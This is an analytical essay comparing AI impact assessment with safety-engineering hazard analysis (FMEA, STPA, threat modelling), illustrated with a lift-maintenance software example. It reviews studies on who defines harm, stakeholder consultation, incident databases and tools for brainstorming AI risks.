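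But the reply doesn't show that meeting requirements proves safety. A team can test a system against its written requirements, but these may leave out something important. If "requirements" instead means everything the system ought to do, including never causing unacceptable harm, then a system that met them all would be safe by definition, but nobody has that complete list to test against. Someone has to look for harm to discover that a requirement is wrong or missing, and testing against the existing list is no substitute. Leveson and Thomas themselves attribute accidents like the missile firing to flawed system design, which can include mistakes in the requirements, so they argue for analysing hazards early enough to shape the requirements.

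Calling this rule "wrong" is also slightly misleading, because the owner has good reason to care about 2,000 daily trips and could keep using the formula for all the main lifts. The rule lacked a limit on what the software could sacrifice for those trips.

If the software uses machine learning, there may be no rule to correct. In the original story, the software learned from usage data, and its developers may have given it only the goal of keeping disruption low. Khlaaf points out that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A reviewer could therefore read the whole design without finding any instruction to neglect lifts that few people use.

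### Harm named without a cause

An impact assessment can leave the opposite gap, which safety engineers complain about. "A wheelchair user could be trapped" is true and important, but a programmer who reads it doesn't know what to change. The fault might be in the ranking, the sensor feed or the handling of complaints, and fixing one wouldn't fix the others. Suppose the programmers add the 5% rule but don't repair the feed. If the readings froze when the accessible lift had a 2% chance of breaking down, the software will go on using 2% while the real figure climbs to 50%, and the new rule will never apply. If they repair the feed but don't change the ranking, the software will receive accurate readings of the lift's terrible condition and still give the lift a score of 2.

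Khlaaf similarly criticises attempts to list every possible harm from machine learning models. Such a list doesn't show how a harm would arise in a particular system, how likely it is there, or how a team should find it. According to Rismani and colleagues, recent studies have found that people who work on responsible AI are frustrated by the lack of systematic methods for connecting a harm to ways to reduce it.

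Several causes may also have to combine before anyone gets hurt, as they did for David. Postponed repairs made the lift unreliable, and the complaints rule kept the manager from finding out. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose battery malfunctioned and produced smoke. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so its valves couldn't open. A warning that passengers might breathe smoke would have been correct, but the designers could have answered that they had already installed a system to remove it.

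Even so, a named harm can be enough to act on, as defenders of impact assessment argue. David's building manager could take the accessible lift out of the software's queue and have a mechanic inspect it every month. This would help whether the problem was the ranking or the feed, and might well be the best first step. But the programmers still wouldn't know what to fix, and the dozens of other buildings would go on using the same software.

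Khlaaf's own template for recording hazards puts harm and cause in the same row. In one example, about a program that classifies skin cancer, the hazard is training data that don't properly represent some groups. The trigger is using the program on a patient whose skin isn't white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The row also has space for mitigations, which become safety requirements. For the lifts, the trigger would be ranking a busy main lift above the only step-free route when that route needs repair, and the effect would be a trapped wheelchair user. Filling in the row would require both the impact assessor's knowledge of who depends on the lift and the engineer's knowledge of how the ranking works.

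### What all three analyses would still miss

All three analyses treated the shortage of mechanics as a given and covered only how the software dealt with it. With enough mechanics, the company could have visited both a lift with a 50% chance of breaking down and one with a 2% chance. Perhaps it bought the software so that it could employ fewer mechanics. An impact assessor could have questioned that purpose, and an STPA analyst could have drawn the system boundary to include whoever sets the maintenance budget.

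They also covered a single building, while the company in the story used the software in dozens. The 5% rule might work well in one building but cause trouble across all of them. Suppose the same mechanics serve 40 buildings, and in a typical week one accessible lift in ten crosses the limit, which makes four urgent repairs. If the mechanics can manage only three, the backlog will grow and they will never get to the main lifts. Some passengers in the main lifts can't climb stairs either, perhaps because of a heart condition, and an analyst who thinks disability only means using a wheelchair will overlook them.

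None of the analyses involved David either, who already knew that the lift was getting worse and that complaining did no good. A short conversation with him could have revealed the problem with the complaints before anyone drew a control diagram.

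## Who decides what counts as harm

Anyone would agree that the lift harmed David when it trapped him for hours. Whether it harmed him in the weeks before the breakdown is more debatable. Suppose he had stopped going out for lunch because he no longer trusted the lift. His employer might call that an inconvenience, while David might feel shut out of something his colleagues do every day. An analyst who agreed with David would have had a reason to examine the lift long before it broke down.

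Safety engineers have seldom had to settle disputes about what counts as harm. Rismani and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally used STPA on technologies where people agree about what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash. Their narrow focus probably helped too. A plane that lands safely every night can still keep people near the runway awake, but an engineer studying crashes could leave noise to environmental regulators. AI developers can't set disputed cases aside so easily, because the dispute can be about the system's main purpose. A welfare office may see a stricter fraud check as protecting public money, while an honest claimant who has to prove the same facts three times sees it as a harm.

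### How a harm becomes an impact

An impact assessment should bring such disputes into the open, but it can also hide them. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that assessors construct impacts for evaluation. The assessors choose something an organisation can measure and act on, and use it as a proxy for the harm. If the proxy is poor, the organisation can improve its results on that measure without helping anyone.

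In environmental assessment, for example, assessors estimate how much more a project will pollute a river than if it didn't go ahead. The people who live nearby care about illness, inedible crops and a river they can no longer enjoy, none of which the assessment measures. Connecting the pollution to a child's problems at school might take a chemist to trace the toxin through groundwater, a doctor to explain what it does to the body, and a psychologist to explain how it affects learning. This gap between what is measured and the harm people experience can be dangerous, as when regulators permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children.

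Assessors need a substitute for harm that they can measure before the harm occurs, such as pollution before anyone falls ill. Metcalf and colleagues accept this, and ask that the measured impacts stay as close as possible to the harms and that people keep checking how closely they match. With AI, a common substitute is the difference in error rates between groups. A hospital might learn that its predictions are less accurate for poorer patients without finding out what happened to the ones it sent home early.

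Assessors also tend to choose impacts that are easy to measure. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, observe that a development project's effect on a city's tax base is easier to measure than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community. They describe choosing what counts as an impact as an ethical decision, because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others', and argue that social, economic and political power shapes that decision.

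An assessment of Facebook shows how poorly the recorded impacts can reflect the actual harm. In 2018 the company had a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, where 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled a conflict in which critics accused Facebook of playing a key role. The assessors worked through a list of internationally recognised rights. Under the right to security, they recorded that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report mentioned genocide only twice and the refugee crisis not at all. Still, together with public pressure, the assessment led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including that of its commander-in-chief.

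Sometimes the system itself predicts a substitute for harm. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again, and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. The writer Virginia Eubanks objected that these are events in an agency's records, not harms to a child. If the tool predicted that a child would be removed, and the authorities then removed the child from a safe home, an assessor checking the tool's accuracy would count the prediction as correct.

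### Losses and boundaries as value judgments

Hazard analysts make the same kind of choice when they list losses. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a loss is a matter of interpretation. In their case study of the image models that artists use to make storyboards, they listed the loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They had consulted people who develop such models and artists who use them. An illustrator who had lost work to the models, or whose pictures had gone into the training data without permission, would probably have put income or consent first.

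STPA works back from a list of losses, so an analyst who leaves illustrators' income off the list has no reason to look for ways the system could reduce it. The rest of the analysis can be careful and complete, and nobody reading it will notice the gap unless they question the list.

Severity scores in FMEA have a similar problem. A benefits agency might score a wrongly stopped payment 3 out of 10, because staff can restore the money within a month. A claimant who could be evicted in that month would score it much higher.

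Choosing the system boundary is also a value judgment, although it looks technical. Drawing the boundary around what a team controls is sensible because it produces tasks the team can carry out, but a company's control depends partly on its earlier decisions. A developer that sells a model through resellers may say it can't control how customers use the model, when it could have put limits in the resellers' contracts. If the analyst accepts this, a business decision has determined which harms are worth analysing.

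In an earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues asked AI practitioners for their views on STPA. Many liked starting with stakeholders and losses, and one called it "much more user oriented". But some found it hard to set meaningful boundaries and wondered how to draw a control structure for ecological harm. Social scientists and ethicists in the group said the first step needed a thorough analysis of values and guidance on what ought to count as harm.

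### Whom companies consult

If a development team can't settle what counts as harm on its own, it can ask the people affected. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official guidance on doing this with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly asking about one particular system, and interviewed ten of them.

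In the guidance, 26 of the 29 organisations expected participation to shift some decision-making power to other people, particularly affected communities, and 22 expected it to help developers anticipate risks. Companies, however, mostly use participation to make products that sell. The most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58% of respondents) or concerns (52%) and to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say.

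Respondents involved typical users in 58% of cases and domain experts in 23%. While 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% had involved any of those people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. At least six in seven of the systems that affected the public therefore went ahead without involving it.

Consultation also tended to come late. The usual methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which normally happen after the company has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its intended users or the non-users it would affect. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

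Kallina and colleagues also report that respondents were no more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. This is weak evidence, at least for the public, because 4% of 130 is about five people, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. The respondents were mostly men and mostly in Britain. They had also chosen to answer a survey about stakeholder involvement, so they may have been keener on involvement than their colleagues elsewhere, in which case ordinary practice is probably worse than the survey suggests.

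These findings weaken the claim that impact assessment represents the people a system affects. The survey covered AI development in general, and a company that does a formal assessment may consult more widely. But if it consults the way most of these respondents did, its developers will guess what belongs in the row for affected non-users. A guess is still better than no row, since one about wheelchair users might have been enough to help David. But it would reflect the developers' view of his interests, which he might not share.

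Inviting people to take part doesn't necessarily give them influence. A company can hold a public meeting and still keep its original list of harms. Watkins and colleagues warn that participation can become a show of caring, and that it can expose a community's weak points to people who would exploit them.

### ECHO and the views of laypeople

Tantalaki and colleagues developed ECHO, the grid that links biases to harms, partly to involve non-experts. They tried it on disease diagnosis and hiring. For each, GPT-4 suggested stakeholders and the researchers kept four: the patient or job applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the hospital or company. They combined these with five kinds of bias to produce 40 short scenarios. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms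 from a fixed list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for every scenario.

For patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common answer, or tied for it, under every kind of bias, and 47% to 80% of respondents chose it. For job applicants, the most common answer overall was lost opportunity. Answers about marginalised patients were less predictable. When the system used a poor stand-in for what it was meant to measure, 79% chose stereotyping and 63% chose denying people the chance to define their own identity. An engineer checking the same system for wrong diagnoses could easily overlook both harms.

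When a diagnosis system was trained on unrepresentative data, 67% of the students surveyed thought its developer's own health or well-being would suffer. Most respondents were studying science or technology, primarily computer science, so they may have been imagining their future jobs.

The statistical support for these patterns is limited. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether different biases led people to choose different harms, with a separate test for each of the eight combinations of field and stakeholder. The result was clear for marginalised patients (p = 0.001), where chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Four more combinations passed only a loose threshold of p < 0.10, which roughly one of the eight tests would pass by chance even if the kind of bias made no difference. Each scenario also had only about 16 responses.

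The students could decide very little, which is the greater limitation for the question of who decides what counts as harm. The researchers chose the stakeholders, the biases and the list of harms. They left out harms to society because these are hard to trace to particular development decisions, so a student who thought hiring software would deepen inequality across a country could not record that concern. Most of the students also did not hold the roles they were judging, though many had presumably been patients or applied for jobs. Tantalaki and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with people who do hold those roles. Letting those people add to the list of harms would be just as useful.

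### Who chooses the stopping point

In either approach, the developer usually picks the stakeholders and decides which harms or losses to record. When Kallina and colleagues asked who determined the scope of stakeholder involvement, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% named senior executives, 35% named the legal team, and only 14% named someone responsible for ethics.

The search for harms has to stop at some point, and the developer also decides when. A company with a launch date has an obvious reason to stop early. Metcalf and colleagues describe a circular problem, the "assessor's regress": an assessment is adequate if it detects the harms a system could cause, but finding out what those harms are requires an assessment. Hazard analysts face the same problem. In the hiking chatbot study, the researchers pursued only three of their 50 hazards.

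Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability needs a separate body that can judge an assessment and demand changes. A company that commissions a study of its own human rights record and then chooses which findings to address is judging itself. Over time, it may also come to define what counts as an adequate assessment.

Defenders of impact assessment can answer that outsiders could do the assessments. Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps. After researchers publicly tested several companies' facial recognition products for racial and gender bias, a follow-up study found significantly less bias in those products than in unaudited ones. But outside auditors often can't see how a system was designed, and they have no power to order changes.

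Another answer is to publish the assessments so that anyone can challenge them, though this depends on how much the organisation publishes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The city's public register lists assessments of the tool's effects on fundamental rights and data protection, but the entry reads only "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes". City staff let the researchers see the full rights assessment. The answer to a question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A welfare claimant might well want to dispute that answer, but would not find it in the register.

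Defenders of STPA can reply that its list of losses gives outsiders an obvious place to contribute. The Avola researchers tested part of this idea. They invited city staff, civil society organisations and the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, to correct a diagram of how the city controls the tool. Civil society staff added complaint routes missing from the register, such as the courts and the data protection authority. Someone from the ombudsman's office suggested that records might be out of date, and the researchers developed this into a scenario in which a caseworker trusts the tool's result and wrongly denies someone benefits.

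Only six people worked on the diagram, and none took part as a claimant. The researchers completed the rest of the analysis, including the losses. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the diagram. One said their work was "more about the human interest", and another noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. So outsiders can improve a control diagram, but some of the people who know most about those affected may find it an unnatural way to describe what goes wrong. It might be better to ask them about losses first, in ordinary language, and leave the diagram to the analysts.

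Even a list written by the people affected would not settle what counts as harm, because they disagree with one another. David wants the mechanics to repair the accessible lift, while the passengers who make 2,000 trips a day in a main lift want that one repaired. Metcalf and colleagues hope that regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities can reach a consensus, since none of them knows enough alone. That seems optimistic for a subject like welfare fraud, where the parties want different things. Someone with authority will often have to choose. The argument for outside assessors and published lists is that other people can then see and contest the choice.

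### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) provide a way to check whether all this is part of a larger quarrel between two research communities, with impact assessment belonging to AI ethics and hazard analysis to AI safety. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, many of them from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both.

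The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field, but many of these papers address narrow questions that give them little reason to discuss it. The scoring also involved judgment. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, their scores agreed only modestly with the model's at first. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

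The divide partly matches the contrast between starting with people and starting with failures. The safety papers contain almost nothing about ways to involve stakeholders in design, or about people who have no means of challenging an automated decision. Only the safety papers use terms for technical bugs and for errors on unfamiliar inputs. Even the 59 papers that seriously try to connect the fields never deal with robustness against attacks.

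In other respects the match is poor. Much AI safety research is about catastrophic risks and the capabilities advanced models might develop, including self-improvement. An engineer using FMEA or STPA normally studies a particular product in a particular place, which is closer to what an impact assessor does. Looking at failures also has strong support within AI ethics. Raji and colleagues first presented their plan for using FMEA in company audits at one of the two ethics conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh even cite "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", which lists many systems that didn't work, as an ethics paper that rejects the safety field's outlook.

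Both fields also study how to find out what people value, and some researchers in each consider it essential to get safety requirements from stakeholders. Moral reasoning comes up in about 31% of the papers that engage closely with the other field, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. One of the fields' disputes is whether anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single goal for an AI system. The welfare office and the honest claimant have the same dispute on a smaller scale when they try to agree on which loss to write down first.

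## Which approach finds the harms that occur

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of which approach better predicts the harms that occur. Such a study would have some teams carry out an impact assessment and others a hazard analysis of the same AI system, then compare their predictions with the harms that followed. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner argue that impact assessment tools are good at finding harms connected with a system's overall purpose but poor at examining its components and controls. They didn't test this claim, though the lift example is consistent with it.

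The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from comparing versions of one approach rather than the two approaches with each other.

### Predicted risks and recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers write about with harms that have happened. The developers' risks come from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Developers use these cards to describe a model and its limitations. The researchers' risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The harms come from 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which contributors compile from news reports. A language model sorted the model card risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories.

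| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

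The first two categories together account for the remaining 40% or so of the researchers' risks.

The developers are only rough proxies for hazard analysts, and the researchers for impact assessors. A developer filling in a model card isn't following FMEA or STPA. The card describes a model that other people will build into products, so the developer has no finished product whose controls they could trace. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85% had nothing of substance there, usually because the developer had left the template blank. When developers did describe risks, they most often raised bias, which is a standard concern of impact assessors.

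The researchers are also a poor match for impact assessors. They mostly wrote about AI in general, whereas an impact assessor asks what one system will do to particular people. Some of their frameworks also cover technical failures. Rao and colleagues point out that many developers are also researchers.

The percentages also measure how much attention developers give to each kind of harm, which is different from whether they predict the harms that occur. A developer could list 100 risks, only four of them about fraud, and still predict a later scam if one of the four describes it exactly. Another could devote 22% of a list to vague warnings about fraud and match the incident figures without predicting any specific scam. Faults that developers fix before release also stay out of the incident database, so part of the gap between 37% and 24% might reflect those fixes.

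### Harms that seldom make the news

Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the risks the researchers identified but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues think the researchers are looking ahead rather than exaggerating, because such harms develop slowly, are hard to trace and get less coverage.

A news story usually needs an event. If a hospital's software sent poorer patients home half a day early for ten years, journalists might never have an event to report, and the patients might not know that software was involved. A fraud victim, by contrast, knows that the money is gone. A database built from news reports will therefore contain too few harms that are slow or that victims can't recognise.

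This bias works against impact assessment, since many of the missing harms are ones assessors hope to find by thinking about communities and inequality. But it doesn't show that the assessors are right, because if nobody records a type of harm, the database can't be used to confirm or refute predictions of it.

### Deliberate misuse

Malicious use appears often in the news, but developers seldom mention it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of all incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence account for another 7%. In one case, criminals used deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

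Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook misuse. The evidence about developers is strong, because misuse made up only 4% of the risks they listed, even after its share had grown fourfold since 2022. The evidence about researchers is weaker. Misuse made up 17% of their risks, not far below its 22% share of incidents, and newspapers' interest in scams could explain the difference. Developers' descriptions of risks are also often too vague to help. One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces" without indicating who might use the faces or against whom.

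Neither approach deals with misuse particularly well. A video generator that produces a convincing fake for a scammer has worked, so an FMEA of its functions would not normally include the scam. An STPA analyst could list the victim's savings as a loss, but would mostly look for controllers who have poor information or make mistakes, and the scammer may have made no mistake. An impact assessor who follows Microsoft's guide will ask about misuse and list hackers as stakeholders, but the guide has no procedure for working out what a determined hacker would do next.

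An assessment form can at least prompt people to consider attackers. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) describes a tool for assessing effects on fundamental rights. The tool's risk categories include component failure, unauthorised use and hacking, and its possible risk sources include malicious actors.

Security engineers go further with *threat modelling*. They consider who might attack a system, what the attacker wants, how the attack could work and what would stop it. Khlaaf distinguishes a threat, which endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, from a hazard, although a threat can lead to a hazard. Car engineers have to consider both. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, a study of connected vehicles, divides existing methods into those that look for functional failures (safety methods), malicious attacks (security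 methods) or both (joint methods).

Threat modelling adds an opponent who reacts to safeguards. If a company stops its video generator from accepting the names of celebrities, a scammer may describe a celebrity's appearance instead, whereas putting a pressure sensor in a train door doesn't make the vision model miss passengers in a new way. For each safeguard, the analyst therefore has to ask what the scammer would try next.

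An analyst using Khlaaf's definition could also go wrong by considering only attacks on the system and missing attacks that people carry out with it. A scammer who pays for a subscription and makes a fake video hasn't broken into anything. The company's data are still confidential, and its product is intact and available. A stakeholder list would help here, because the victims may never have used the product.

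### Workshops on a chatbot and kidney transplants

An experiment can show what a team would find by following a particular method, which incident figures can't. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people, who imagined that they worked for the company developing an AI system. Six teams considered a companion chatbot that offers emotional support, and the other four considered a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants.

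Each team used one of three methods. In the *Futures Wheel*, a team imagines that the system has become common and asks what would happen next, then asks the same question about each answer. This produces three rings of increasingly distant consequences. In *Empathy Mapping*, the team chooses a stakeholder and works out what that person would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. The third method was free brainstorming, which only the chatbot teams used. For each combination of system and method, one team had help from an AI tool and another did not. Five annotators then rated each idea.

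The better method depended on the system. For the chatbot, the annotators rated the severity of the risks from Empathy Mapping at an average of 3.61 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the first ring of the Futures Wheel. For the kidney system, Empathy Mapping averaged 3.30 and the first ring averaged 3.95. This may be because it is fairly easy to imagine how a lonely person might feel about a chatbot, while harm in transplant allocation can come from how a decision about one patient affects everyone else on the waiting list.

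More distant consequences were also less convincing. For the chatbot, average plausibility fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third. Free brainstorming scored 3.72, so the Futures Wheel's structure didn't make risks more plausible. The distant risks could still be real, since people may find a slow or indirect harm hard to believe until it happens.

The AI tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, could offer hints, suggest risks, group similar ideas and find related incidents. It helped the chatbot teams more than the kidney teams. With it, the chatbot teams produced 48% more ideas, including benefits and mitigations, but only 20% more risks (96, up from 80). The annotators rated the risks these teams found with the tool as more plausible, more likely and more severe.

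For the kidney system, the number of risks rose from 42 to 46, and most of the ratings changed little. The AI-assisted teams identified risks that were more specific to the system and produced about twice as many mitigations. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. Newer models have far more knowledge than GPT-4.1, so they might do better on specialised subjects.

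Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks the AI suggested were mainly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought of more systemic and long-term risks. A team that relied heavily on the tool might therefore produce a list more like a developer's. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, partly because participants preferred to think of their own first. But one participant found that when time was short, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

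These results are suggestive at best. Only one team worked on each combination of system, method and AI help, so a single talented team could account for a difference. The annotators worked in law or AI engineering, which doesn't qualify them to judge how badly a transplant decision could hurt a patient. Nobody checked the ratings against harms that had occurred. The workshops compared ways of imagining effects on people and didn't include a hazard analysis, so we don't know whether an engineer tracing the system's parts would have found something else.

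### Tools that suggest harms

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two influential earlier tools that help people imagine harms. AHA! (2023) generated examples of how an AI system's failures could hurt different stakeholders. Farsight (2024) was for people writing instructions for language models. It found news reports of incidents relevant to the planned product and suggested uses, stakeholders and harms that the user could explore and edit.

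RiskLens ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product. A language model used as a judge rated its recommendations above those of a simpler system in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% when the products were newer than those used for training. This suggests that the tool finds relevant precedents, but Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the new products later caused similar harm.

AHA! and Farsight mostly helped individuals, and critics of such tools say that a single language model tends to suggest familiar risks. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tried to get more varied risks by having language models play the stakeholders. Their program starts with five roles, such as developer, regulator and user. It asks each simulated stakeholder who else the system affects, then asks the new ones the same question. The stakeholders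 form a network in which each receives risks from its neighbours and suggests more. One version prioritises risks from stakeholders who connect otherwise separate groups.

A simulated product manager raised the risk that a companion chatbot would be incompatible with existing infrastructure, while a simulated parent suggested that a child could become too reliant on the chatbot and fail to develop friendships. Expert raters considered the parent's risk much more novel, although researchers had written about similar harms before.

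On a five-point scale, the networked stakeholders scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than a single language model and 0.5 points higher than simulated stakeholders without a network. However, Zhou and colleagues scored only risks that matched something human practitioners had suggested. They found matches for 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks, or 44%, so a company that used only the simulation could have missed many of the others.

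Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the simulation could help real people. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Five teams started with risks from practitioners and six with the same number of risks from the simulation. All the teams then used the Futures Wheel.

The teams that started with simulated risks listed 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for the teams that started with the practitioners' risks. The difference came entirely from the second and third rings. The teams with simulated risks listed more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4) and an average of 3.5 failures or limitations of the AI system. The other teams listed no system failures.

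That last result shows that a team that relies on imagining consequences for people can fill three rings with them and never ask how the software might break. It also shows that a team's starting list can influence what it finds. But Zhou and colleagues counted these risks without rating them, and the annotators in the earlier workshops had found risks in the outer rings less plausible. The extra risks may therefore include both valuable discoveries and far-fetched ideas.

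Zhou and colleagues warn companies not to use simulated stakeholders as a substitute for real ones or present their output to regulators as evidence of consultation. A language model can caricature a marginalised group, and it has no experience of its own. Companies already consult few of the people their systems affect, and a simulated parent who is cheap and always available could make it harder to justify the expense of talking to a real one.

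### FMEA and STPA on the same system

Comparisons between hazard analysis methods are more direct. *Beyond the ML Model*, by Rismani and her co-authors, applies both FMEA and STPA to the development of a text-to-image system, without adapting either method to social harms. It covers preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and use by artists.

FMEA produced 22 failure modes for the data stage. Ten concerned performance, such as a filter removing so much data that the model produces poor images. The other twelve had clear social or ethical consequences. For instance, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, many of which start in marginalised communities. The system could then misinterpret prompts from artists in those communities. The researchers found this problem by asking how an ordinary filter could go wrong, and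 they knew of no earlier discussion of it.

STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions for the same stage, including the one about new English words. It also revealed problems between teams, such as the risk that the staff responsible for ethical guidelines would send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use, which could let harmful content into the training data. The FMEA covered only the steps of the filtering process, so it had no row for late requirements. An analyst could have added one, but STPA prompted analysts to consider the delay by treating both teams as controllers.

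This is good evidence that hazard analysis can find social harms, but weaker evidence that it can find them without help from impact assessment. At their workshops with artists, the researchers had presented a taxonomy of social harms and discussed which ones the artists expected, much as an impact assessor might have done. Even with this preparation, the STPA's list of losses left out artists' income and consent. The same researcher also led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

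Leveson and Thomas say that STPA finds more than older methods in less time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested such claims at the University of Stuttgart in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven and had them apply fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They counted how many different safety requirements the students found and measured how long they took.

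The students found more requirements with STPA but needed more time. The methods showed no statistically significant difference in how easy they were to use or understand. The experiment supports the claim that STPA finds more but contradicts the claim that it is quicker, at least for beginners. Experienced analysts might work faster.

The measure also favours STPA, because STPA is meant to produce requirements, whereas FMEA produces a ranked list of failures. A longer list of requirements isn't necessarily safer, because ten minor requirements could matter less than one that keeps train doors from closing on a passenger. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also studied systems whose dangers are widely agreed, so their results are weak evidence on whether STPA would be better than FMEA, let alone an impact assessment, at finding the harms of a welfare system.

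### What a decisive test would measure

A better test would compare predictions with what happened. For example, in *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) took 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each as a description of a planned system, as though nothing had gone wrong yet. They checked whether their program, which searches published sources for evidence, identified the type of risk that had led to the incident. They also made up 120 pairs of a system and a risk that didn't apply to it.

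The program recognised the risk in 196 of the 200 incidents, and an ordinary language model recognised it in 199. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 200, so the made-up pairs are essential for measuring false alarms. The researchers' program gave false alarms on 33 of these pairs and the ordinary model on 32. When the researchers instead asked whether something was *not* a risk, the ordinary model's false alarms rose to 55. Their program's fell to 11, but it missed 23 of the real risks.

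Recognising a risk that someone has already named is much easier than thinking of it, so a fair test of impact assessment and hazard analysis would give teams only the description of the system. Judging their answers would also take more than a literature search. In one case, Tirupathi and colleagues' program rejected the risk that software for predicting house prices would be inaccurate, because it had found research on highly accurate models. In the real incident, Zillow, an American property company, closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate.

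To compare the methods decisively, researchers could randomly assign many teams to an impact assessment, an FMEA, an STPA or free brainstorming, with the same documents, access and time. Reviewers who don't know which method each team used would then match the predictions to the harms that occurred. They would measure the share of harms each team predicted, weighted by severity, and count the predictions that never came true. They would also record whether each prediction identified the cause well enough for a programmer to act on it. For example, "The lift may harm disabled people" should score lower than a prediction that the software would keep postponing repairs to the only step-free route.

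The researchers would have to look for harms in complaints, appeals and interviews with people the system affects, not only in the news. Otherwise the test would undercount slow harms, as the incident database does. They would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a harm.

How much the two methods overlap may matter more than which one predicts more harms. Suppose ten harms occur, of which the impact assessors predict six and the hazard analysts five, with two in common. Together they have predicted nine. But a second team would probably predict some additional harms whichever method it used, so the fair comparison is with two teams using the same method. If two teams of impact assessors would have predicted only seven, combining the approaches is worth the trouble.

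When the approaches are tested on new systems, a good prediction may lead the developer to prevent the harm, and the prediction would then look like a false alarm. Researchers could avoid this by keeping predictions secret until the test ends, but they could hardly do so if a team had found a way for the system to kill someone. Testing on older systems avoids both problems, provided that the analysts don't already know what harms those systems caused.

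## Whether the findings change the system

A correct prediction protects people only if someone acts on it. If an assessor had warned that the lift software might neglect the accessible lift, somebody would still have had to change how the software ranked repairs, and the assessor probably couldn't have done that. Interviews with people who do this work suggest that many findings don't lead to changes in the system.

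### Finding risks without the power to fix them

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 AI practitioners about STPA between June and August 2022. The participants came from six companies, and all worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers, so the interviews mostly reflect the views of people who find risks rather than those who would have to fix them.

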